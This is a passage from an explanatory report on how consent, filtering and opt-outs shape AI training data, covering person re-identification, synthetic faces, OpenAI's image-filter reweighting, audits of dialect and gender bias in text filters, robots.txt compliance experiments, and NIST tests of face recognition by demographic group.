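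But their title is too broad, because tracking is only one use of the footage. In *Person Re-ID in 2025*, Balasubramanian (2026) tested the matching task itself. He compared CLIP, a general encoder, with CLIP-ReID, a version trained further on MSMT17, a set of surveillance pictures of 4,101 people. He also tested SigLIP2, a newer general encoder. The scores below are mean average precision, which reaches 100% when a model ranks every correct picture of a person above every wrong one. The table shows only the better of two SigLIP2 versions.

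| Test pictures | CLIP | CLIP-ReID | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 0.11% | 66.22% | 5.64% |
| Market-1501 (campus cameras) | 0.43% | 50.59% | 5.97% |
| DukeMTMC-reID (campus cameras) | 0.26% | 58.28% | 9.11% |
| LasT (varied scenes) | 0.28% | 16.32% | 14.01% |
| CelebReID (press and street photographs) | 0.68% | 7.93% | 15.32% |

Training on surveillance footage greatly improved results on similar footage, even from cameras at other universities. It helped less with varied scenes, and SigLIP2, the newer general encoder, was almost twice as good on photographs of celebrities. Balasubramanian suspects that SigLIP2 had already learned from web pictures of those celebrities. If so, this is another case of people becoming easier to find because their images were in a training set.

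The two papers can both be right. A tracker follows people from one moment to the next and can use their last position, so it may gain little from a better description of their appearance. Matching people across separate cameras depends much more on appearance. Clothing colour may account for part of CLIP-ReID's advantage, because it is a good clue as long as people don't change their clothes. CLIP-ReID had its lowest score on CelebReID, which was designed to include changes of clothing, but those photographs also differ from surveillance footage in many other ways.

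Pranav and Lauscher have good evidence that developers could train pedestrian trackers without this footage and lose no accuracy. Their result doesn't show that surveillance datasets are useless for matching people across cameras. The alternative also doesn't fully solve the consent problem, since CLIP was trained on about 400 million captioned images from the internet. And a better score for matching people doesn't necessarily mean a safer system, because the same ability can be used to find a lost child or to follow a journalist across a city.

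### Consented and synthetic faces

The first face datasets used photographs taken with permission. In 1996, the US Department of Defense spent $6.5 million on FERET, a collection of 14,126 pictures of 1,200 consenting people. *Cutting Corners to Recognize Faces* explains that models trained on such datasets did badly in the real world, partly because the lighting and poses varied so little. Researchers released the first scraped face dataset in 2007. According to Dulhanty and Wong, Google trained a 2015 system on 200 million private images of 8 million people.

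The later systems trained on scraped data also used different methods and thousands of times as many pictures, so their better results don't show that consent makes face recognition inaccurate. A consented set with varied lighting, ages and poses might work much better than FERET did, but it would be expensive. Developers have begun to build such sets for testing, which requires far fewer pictures than training.

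Images of synthetic people are the cheaper substitute. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), which reviews and evaluates synthetic training sets for face recognition, concludes that they can give reliable accuracy while reducing demographic bias, labelling errors and privacy problems. It also reports that few companies or researchers have adopted them, mainly because the field lacks standard tests and thorough validation. Developers have also used game engines to create whole-body sets such as RandPerson, with 8,000 characters, and UnrealPerson, with 3,000.

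Tests on celebrity photographs probably understate how well synthetic data work. A model trained on scraped pictures may already have learned from some of the people in the test, an advantage that a model trained only on invented faces lacks. The *Goldilocks* paper offers two test sets that avoid this problem by using images from a controlled collection that shares no people with the popular training sets. Models generally did worse on these than on most older tests, but the new sets are also deliberately harder, with one focused on difficult facial hair and the other on bad exposure.

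The privacy gain depends on how developers make the artificial people. *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition* (2026) used an image generator that had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of web pictures. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, object that ImageNet contains personal information taken without consent, and built a replacement without any people in it. A general encoder can start from pictures without people, but a generator of realistic faces has to learn from real faces, and the people in those pictures may not have consented either.

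More variety in the training images does not always help. The same 2026 study compared its method with existing ways of enlarging small re-identification datasets. One of these, which alters real pictures, raised mean average precision from 85.4% to 86.4% on one dataset but lowered it from 74.1% to 57.4% on another.

A developer can generate equal numbers of faces for every demographic group, but the experiments with real faces show that equal numbers don't guarantee equal errors. If the generator learned from few pictures of a group, the faces it generates for that group may also look too much alike, and a recognition model trained on them would learn little about how to tell real members of the group apart. A convincing test would be to train the same model separately on equal numbers of scraped, consented and synthetic faces, then measure false matches and false non-matches for each group.

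### How OpenAI corrected its image filter

The filters for DALL·E 2 show how exclusion can affect a model that generates images of people instead of identifying them. OpenAI first trained classifiers on a few hundred images it wanted to remove and a few hundred it wanted to keep, then improved them in two ways. To reduce false alarms, staff labelled images that a classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To find violent and sexual images that the classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, noted which known examples they tended to get wrong, and searched the dataset for similar images.

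The finished filters removed more pictures of women than of men, so OpenAI then had to work out how much extra weight to give each remaining image in training. It illustrated the problem with a dataset split evenly between pictures of cats and dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures, cats make up two thirds of what is left. Counting every remaining dog picture twice would restore the balance.

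Real images don't come in two neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one. It saw equal numbers from each. The weight for an image was

weight = P(full dataset | image) / P(filtered dataset | image)

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the full set and 1/3 of the filtered set. The classifier should therefore give a dog picture a 60% chance of coming from the full set, so its weight would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 of the full set and 2/3 of the filtered set, so a cat picture would get a weight of 0.75. Each dog picture then counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the equal shares of the full set.

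OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would detect only broad kinds of picture that had become less common. A very powerful classifier might have learned the filters' exact rule. It would then have given every surviving image the same weight, because none of them broke the rule, and the imbalance would have remained.

When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its output on the prompts that had revealed bias became much more like the unfiltered model's.

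By OpenAI's caption counts, the filters cut mentions of "woman" relative to "man" by only 8.5%, which looks too small to explain the almost entirely male results for "a ceo". The filters may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women that were relevant to that prompt, or the model may have amplified a modest male majority in the training data. Either way, a developer who looked only at word counts could easily miss a large change in output.

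Weighting can't bring back a kind of image that a filter has removed completely, and if only a few examples remain, the model has to learn from the same few repeatedly. In separate tests, OpenAI found that the model tended to reproduce images that had many near-copies in the training data. Weighting an image heavily has an effect similar to repeating it, so it might encourage the same copying.

OpenAI removed near-duplicates to prevent that copying, which could expose private photographs or infringe copyright. This took out almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the sex and violence filters. Human judges slightly preferred the resulting model, and OpenAI found no copied training images in a search over 50,000 prompts. Although this removal was larger, it improved the output rather than distorting it as the filters had, probably because most of the duplicates added little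 to the remaining images.

### Later image generators

For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for particular material, such as graphic sexual images and hateful pictures. This left more images to train on and reduced the bias against drawing women. In an early trial, the results skewed the other way, and the people pictured tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI then had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to specify a more varied range of people.

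An early version of DALL·E 3 could still draw nudity and other sexual content, sometimes without being asked, so OpenAI also built a classifier to check finished pictures. To teach it to notice small offensive areas, the company pasted pieces of 100,000 racy images into 100,000 harmless ones. On 64 difficult images, the classifier caught 48.4% before this training and 64.1% after it. Checking three overlapping parts of each picture raised the figure to 78.1%. OpenAI used explicit pictures to train the safeguard while keeping the most explicit ones out of the generator's training data. A developer who deleted all such material on principle would have had trouble building the classifier.

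OpenAI has since relied more on safeguards outside the training data. The *GPT-4o System Card* explains that most of OpenAI's effective measures come after pretraining because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a similar approach for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI still filters personal information and explicit material from the training data, but it also checks each request, any picture the user supplies and the finished image.

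In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, the main version of Images 2.5 let through an unsafe image 1.09% of the time. For sexual prompts, the rate was 0.52%. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of those prompts, and the model produced a safe picture for the remaining 10.4%. The test covered the whole system, so it can't show what the model would have drawn without the safeguards or how much the training filter contributed. The card reports no figures on how often women or any other group appear in the model's pictures, so we can't tell from it whether the current filters have the side effect OpenAI found in 2022.

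## Audits of whose text filters and opt-outs remove

Developers of language models seldom report whose writing their filters remove, so outside researchers have to measure it themselves. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most of the recent ones describe their filtering in too little detail to reproduce.

An audit compares a dataset before and after filtering, or runs published filters on a sample of web pages and counts what they would delete. Auditors usually don't train a model on what is left, so they can show whose text the filters remove, but not whether a model trained on the rest understands those people less well or treats them worse.

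### Banned words in C4

The best-known audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, the dataset behind several of the toxicity experiments. C4's creators started from web pages that Common Crawl archived in April 2019. One filtering step deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms, whatever the page was about. Dodge, Sap and colleagues released versions of the dataset with and without that step.

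The list removed 30 million of the 395 million documents, or about 8%, but these held 21% of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest, presumably because a longer document is more likely to contain a listed word.

The losses also differed greatly by dialect, which Dodge and colleagues estimated by running a classifier on the words of each page. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. It also disproportionately removed text about LGBTQ+ people. Many of the banned words are sexual, so the list removes sex education and harmless mentions of body parts along with pornography.

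The worked example of the learning curve used almost the same removal rates, and error rose far more for the smaller group than for the larger one. The difference is probably smaller for real dialects, because a language model learns much of what it needs for one dialect of English from the others.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same dialect classifier to count documents in African American English in both versions of C4. They found 447,032 in the version made without the word list and 280,604 in the version made with it, which is 37% fewer. But the classifier was trained on tweets, and they found that it often mislabels web pages. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read some of the pages it had labelled as African American English. They recognised features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability of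 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the pages where they recognised none were lists of search terms or of rappers' names.

The 42% figure therefore covers both pages written in the dialect and pages that only share some of its vocabulary. The rate for everyday African American English could be quite different, and may well be lower if pages about rap contain more of the banned words.

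The list achieved part of its purpose. The native speakers judged a larger share of the dialect text inappropriate or stereotyped in the version without the list. Even with the list, they thought 29% of the text was inappropriate for a model to produce and 25% reinforced stereotypes, though they hardly agreed on either question. They also suspected that about half of the pages that did show features of the dialect were not written by native speakers. Some of these pages were companies' social media posts in imitation slang.

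Restoring the deleted pages would therefore give a model more text in the dialect, but not necessarily a better picture of how people speak it. Deas and colleagues advise developers of medical and legal systems to check that their sources and filters leave representative examples. Recordings of ordinary conversation would help most, but few are available online.

### Why filters mistake dialect for abuse

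A word list ignores context, so it treats an insult and a friendly greeting alike if both contain a listed word. A classifier can use context, but Xu and colleagues pointed out that it reproduces the mistakes of its human raters. Suppose 1,000 comments contain a certain word, of which 900 are friendly remarks between speakers of a dialect and 100 are toxic. If the raters mark a third of the friendly ones as toxic, 400 comments will be labeled toxic, and the classifier will learn that the word signals a 40% chance of toxicity instead of 10%. A filter that removes comments scoring above 0.3 would then delete every comment with that word unless something else in the text lowered the score.

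In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters called it offensive significantly less often. Developers can therefore keep the filter and reduce the error by giving raters better information.

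The bias extends beyond toxicity filters. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American English and in the mainstream English of white Americans. Thirteen of the filters rated the African American English documents as less worth keeping on average. Some of these 13 look for toxicity, but others check whether a text is in English or resembles good writing. The African American English documents were about a third shorter, which may have affected some scores. The team also compared average scores, so the results don't show how many documents each filter would delete.

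Quality filters may remove far more African American English than filters for offensive content do. The word list used to filter offensive content from C4 reduced the dialect's share of documents from 0.11% to 0.07%. The dialect makes up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web dataset, but only 0.0009%, about a thirtieth as much, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's educational pages. A developer who dropped every ethical filter but kept the educational one would still have almost no African American English in the training data.

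### Women and transgender people

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on English pages that Common Crawl archived in August 2024. They looked for sentences that name people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and used it to look up each person's sex and origin. They sorted people into Western and "post-colonial", which includes people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that six of the filters removed.

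| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

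The filters for harmful text usually removed more mentions of women than of men, as OpenAI's image filters did. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so some of the difference reflects the filters' purpose. The two quality filters removed more mentions of men and were poor at removing toxic text. The one based on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

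These removals are too small to change the overall balance much. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before any filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list. Most of the imbalance came from the web pages themselves and from Wikidata, which covers more men than women. A 4% loss of text about a group also hardly changes how well a model learns about that group. The loss could still matter if it were concentrated in text whose content the model can't learn elsewhere, such as advice on sexual health, but the audit did not sort the text by subject.

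A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), reports much larger differences. It tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input or output for harmful content. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people. The guardrails also flagged more of the sentences mentioning transgender people. Alibaba's flagged 68.3%, compared with 43.6% for cisgender people, and Meta's flagged 38.1%, compared with 21.5%. A list of slurs flagged slightly more of the sentences mentioning cisgender people because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

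Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the word list doesn't necessarily delete three quarters of everything on the web about transgender people. If the filters together flagged 5% of all sentences about transgender people and 10% of those about cisgender people, the word list would flag 3.8% and 4.9% respectively, so the cisgender group would have the higher rate. For women, the earlier audit's figures for all mentions confirm the direction of the difference. The 2026 paper gives no such figures for transgender people, so how much text about them the filters remove is still unknown.

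The result for Central Americans needs similar caution. The word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned them, and Meta's guardrail flagged 95.9%. The team analysed any region with at least 50 sentences, so a few similar websites could have produced these rates.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One filter, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The students wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical information, and 54 because they expressed a political view.

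This is good evidence that the filters flag a lot of harmless text, but the percentages probably overstate the error rate. The team chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample contained fewer clear cases of abuse than a random one would. The students also judged single sentences, whereas most filters delete whole documents, and a harmless sentence may come from an abusive page. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because both wanted to keep most of them. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46.

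The same audit suggests that the filters miss some of the material that people most often want removed on ethical grounds. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. About a third of the alerts from Meta's guardrail concerned privacy and another third intellectual property, which none of the four filters looks for. Many of these may be false alarms, since the students often disagreed with the guardrails. But a developer who runs only a toxicity filter has done little for people who object because they never agreed to the use of their data.

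### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

Opt-outs let website owners exclude their own text, so what goes missing depends on which owners opt out. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that often publish false claims. They took both lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates the accuracy of news outlets, and checked each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 AI crawlers.

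Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, those shares were 23% and 4.6%. Popularity explains some of the difference, because large sites manage crawlers more actively, but the gap remained among less popular sites.

By May 2025, about 52% of the reputable sites' robots.txt files and 5% of the misinformation sites' files barred GPTBot. Misinformation sites made up 17% of the working sites in the study, but they would make up about 28% of the sites GPTBot could still read if it obeyed every file. These shares count every site equally, whatever its size, and the study's list is not a random sample of the web.

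Some websites block AI crawlers directly, by refusing to send pages to a program that identifies itself as one, instead of relying on robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. The figures for another Anthropic crawler were 18.0% and 10.2%. The difference between the two groups' robots.txt files therefore exaggerates the difference in what crawlers can collect. The team did not examine any training data, so it could not tell whether the difference had affected any model.

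Opt-outs are also less deliberate than they look. European copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible pages for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, which for online content must be done with a machine-readable signal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these signals. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) collected the signals of 3.4 million websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, and worked out who had written them by comparing the signal files with the templates of web hosts and online shop platforms.

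Only 0.7% of German sites and 3.8% of Czech sites on his lists opted out. Platforms' default settings accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. In Czechia, nearly all of these default opt-outs came from Shoptet, which hosts online shops and appears to have introduced its default against AI training within a few weeks in August and September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Defaults against training applied to 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on themselves applied to at most 2.1%.

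Lawenda calls this delegated consent. It weakens the moral argument in particular cases, since a shopkeeper who has never heard of the setting has not refused anything. But because few people change optional settings, not opting out is also poor evidence of agreement. For safety, the kind of site that opts out matters more. Losing the product pages of thousands of small Czech shops will probably not make a model dangerous. But popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest, and 31% of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 opted out. Lawenda also cites an audit of three training datasets in which 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of sites.

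### Training with and without the refused pages

To find out whether opt-outs make models worse, somebody has to train a model both ways. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, did so with language models of 1.5 billion parameters. They started from FineWeb-Edu and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt file barred AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed them when Common Crawl first collected the page. That took out 8% of the text, much of it from large news, science and health sites. They define the data compliance gap as

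gap = score of the model trained on all pages − score of the model trained without refused pages

A positive gap means that respecting the opt-outs lowers performance. Only the choice of pages can differ between the models, so both trained on 100 billion tokens.

Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all pages averaged 42.5% and the compliant model averaged 42.8%. The compliant model's advantage comes entirely from one test, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, the model trained on all pages leads by about 0.3 points. These differences are too small to show that either model is better, so the result is best read as no measurable loss from compliance.

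Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. The average score was 42.6%, and scores did not fall on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. The team thinks the news survived in other places. The share of documents that had a run of 50 words or word pieces in common with a *New York Times* page was 0.354% before the opt-outs took effect and 0.267% afterwards, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. This is reassuring about what models know but disappointing for the newspaper, because much of its work remained in the dataset after it had refused permission.

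The compliant model was noticeably worse on two kinds of factual question. One kind requires facts from tables and lists. The other consists of statements altered to fool a language model, so a weakness there could make a model easier to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models resist such false claims. The lower score on these statements is the only sign in their results that opt-outs might make a model more prone to falsehood, and it comes from a small model that had not yet had any post-training.

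Excluding the refused pages most clearly hurt performance in medicine. For this test, the team took a model trained only on permitted pages and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, which in some versions included the refused pages on one subject. The table shows the results for a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in total.

| Refused pages put back | Questions on biomedical research | Public health and science claims |
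|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6% | 45.6% |
| Medicine | 63.0% | 46.9% |

Medical pages raised the scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Pages on other subjects changed them by up to 1.1 points, so the medical effect stands out only slightly. The effect did not appear consistently in a model trained on only 100 billion tokens, possibly because that model had not learned enough to benefit from specialist sources. If so, the effect could be larger in commercial models, which train on far more text. The tests use research questions and published claims, so they don't measure how often a patient would get bad advice.

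Opt-outs also had a modest benefit. When the researchers gave the models the openings of *New York Times* articles, the longest passage that the compliant model copied was on average 8% shorter than the longest copied by the model trained on everything. The compliant model also answered slightly fewer factual questions about the articles correctly, 27.5% compared with 28.9%.

Two features of the experiment could hide a larger effect. First, FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational pages, which probably removed most misinformation sites before the researchers applied any opt-outs. The effect might be larger for a developer who trains on less filtered web pages. Second, Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that had already barred its crawler were missing from both models' training data. Lawenda found that 4.3% of sites in a random sample of registered Slovak domains opted out, compared with 2.9%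 of the sites that Common Crawl had recorded. The gap that Fan and colleagues measured is therefore the effect of applying opt-outs retroactively to an archive that already excluded many sites that had opted out.

None of these studies tested how well the two kinds of model judge the false stories that misinformation sites spread. That would test the worry directly, and it would need a training set that hadn't already been filtered for educational quality.

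### Models trained on permitted data

Apertus is a practical test on a much larger scale. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and several of the researchers who measured the compliance gap worked on it. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe applying the opt-outs of January 2025 to web pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They treated sites with no readable robots.txt file as not having opted out.

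The team also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, kept only program code under permissive licences, and removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages from its general web data. During training, it left a small share of the tokens out of the error calculation to stop the model from learning passages word for word. This prevented exact copying even of passages that had appeared 128 times.

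The table compares the models before post-training with others of similar size. The first score is the average of six tests of general language understanding, and the second is from a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama is made by Meta, Qwen by Alibaba, and OLMo by the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data.

| Model | Language understanding | Knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 61.6% |
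| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4% | 71.9% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 65.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 83.3% |

Apertus matches most of its rivals in language understanding. The small version also does about as well on the exam as Llama and OLMo, but the large one is well behind all three competitors. The missing pages are a doubtful explanation, because both versions were trained on much the same data and only the large one falls so far short. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their two sizes is unusually narrow and that they had no time to find the best training settings for the large model. About 40% of the training text was also in languages other than English. Either the settings or the language mix could explain more of the shortfall than an 8%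 loss of English text.

One of their tests, TruthfulQA, uses questions that invite common misconceptions. After post-training, the small Apertus scored 56.7%, compared with 55.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 56.5% for OLMo 2 7B. The large one scored 61.2%, compared with 66.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and 73.2% for OLMo 2 32B. If opt-outs had tilted the training data strongly towards misinformation, the small model should also have scored below its counterparts. But the models had different post-training, which can change such scores a great deal, so the comparison can only rule out a large effect.

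Other developers have adopted parts of this approach. Fan and colleagues report that Apple's crawler follows robots.txt when it collects text for the company's models, and that DeepMind chose code for AlphaCode, a programming model, according to its licence. Neither example includes a second model trained on the excluded material for comparison. Apertus doesn't have one either, and training another 70-billion-parameter model only to measure the effect of the opt-outs would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to continue training the finished model on the medical pages excluded by opt-outs, as Fan and colleagues did with their small model, and see whether its medical answers improve.

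## Tests of face recognition systems by demographic group

Auditors of text filters can see which pages developers removed, but they seldom train a model on the rest. By contrast, companies that sell face recognition systems rarely disclose their training pictures, but government laboratories have tested the finished systems on photographs of millions of people and counted the errors for each demographic group.

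### One threshold, two groups

Face recognition systems do two jobs. In one-to-one verification, a system compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or a passport gate checks a traveller. In one-to-many search, it compares one picture with a gallery, which is a database of stored pictures, such as the photographs police take after arrests.

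A system normally applies the same threshold to everybody. Suppose that in each of two groups, the similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.10. The average score is 0.20 in group A and 0.25 in group B, perhaps because the model learned less about how to tell people in group B apart. A threshold of 0.60 is then 4 standard deviations above group A's average but only 3.5 above group B's.

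| Threshold | False match rate, group A | False match rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 | 7 |
| 0.70 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 294,000 | 12 |

A small difference between two groups' average scores produces a large difference in their false match rates. Raising the threshold makes false matches far rarer in both groups but increases the ratio between the two rates.

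Now suppose the police search for someone who isn't in the gallery, which holds 100,000 people from each group. If false matches occur only within a group, the average number of innocent people flagged in each search is n·f, where n is the number of people from that group in the gallery and f is the group's false match rate. The false alarm rate, which is the share of these searches that flag at least one wrong person, is

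1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a threshold of 0.60, each search flags about 3 innocent people if the person sought belongs to group A and 23 if they belong to group B. At 0.70, the false alarm rates are 2.8% and 28.8%, so 1,000 searches for each group would flag about 29 innocent people from group A and 340 from group B. A false match rate that is acceptable for unlocking a phone can make searches of a large gallery useless, because each search could falsely match anyone on file.

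The frequency of false alarms also depends on the make-up of the gallery. If the gallery held 12 times as many people from group A as from group B, false alarms would be about equally common in searches for either group. But each person on file from group B would still be 12 times as likely as someone from group A to be flagged in a search for a member of their own group.

### NIST's 2019 tests

Public concern about biased face recognition owes much to *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It found far more errors for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. Microsoft then quickly improved its program's results for Black women by balancing the training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.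 These programs don't identify people, as face recognition does, and Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that people had widely cited such results as evidence against face recognition.

Grother and his colleagues work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race. For the other photographs, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute for race, and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

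False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In the high-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Children and old people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

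Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white ones. In one-to-many searches, NIST could not detect a difference in false alarms between groups for some algorithms, including ones from the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC. By many measures, the NEC algorithm was also the most accurate NIST had tested, so developers don't necessarily have to give up accuracy to treat groups equally.

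A test can easily miss these gaps. Many academic studies set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false match rate, which hides the difference that a single threshold would produce. The results also depend on which pairs of faces are compared. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which pairs of strangers matched by age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairs.

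The gaps also matter less in some searches. Investigators often use no threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, even if the right person is not on file. The algorithm's false alarm rate is then 100% for every group, and the outcome depends on how well a human reviewer judges the list.

### How far the gaps have narrowed

NIST still tests new algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, compares good-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, for 50 such groups. The Federation of American Scientists used the tables to calculate how much false match rates differ between groups in the ten best-performing systems.

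| Groups compared | Average ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women and men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

With the best system overall, women over 65 from West Africa had 358 times the false match rate of men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. The system wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of different women in the first group, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of men in the second. The 358-fold difference is less reliable than the averages because it compares extreme cases among 50 groups, some of them small.

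The gap between women and men is no smaller than the range NIST reported in 2019. The gap between regions looks smaller than the hundredfold differences reported that year, but the comparison isn't fair because the newer figures are averages for the best systems only. Comparing successive versions of the same company's product is a better guide. Of eight companies with at least four versions each, Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced all three gaps. The gaps grew for the Chinese company SenseTime, and the other four companies had mixed results.

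Average accuracy has improved much more consistently. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of true matches that the best verification systems missed fell by about two thirds at the same overall false match rate. The ratio between groups' error rates can stay the same even when every group's rate falls. If one group's error rate drops from 2% to 1% and another's from 4% to 2%, the gap halves in percentage points but the ratio is still 2.

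Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that the gap between racial groups is only about 1.5-fold in practice. Some of the larger gaps in NIST's figures may come from faulty records, since a correct match will look false if the person appears under two names. But Klare's company has an interest in a low figure, and the Federation cites no published data to support his.

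For searches, NIST uses a gallery of 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, highlights one false alarm rate that was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and another that was about 19 times as high for West African women. It also highlights an algorithm whose rate for every group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women.

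The gallery's composition distorts these ratios, because it contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each false alarm rate by the number of women from the same group on file would lower the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raise the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. This adjustment is rough, since some people have several photographs on file, but it suggests that the ratio for West African women would be much higher than 19 in a gallery with more of them.

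### The UK police test

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people detained at police stations, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, reports tests of the Cognitec software used for these searches.

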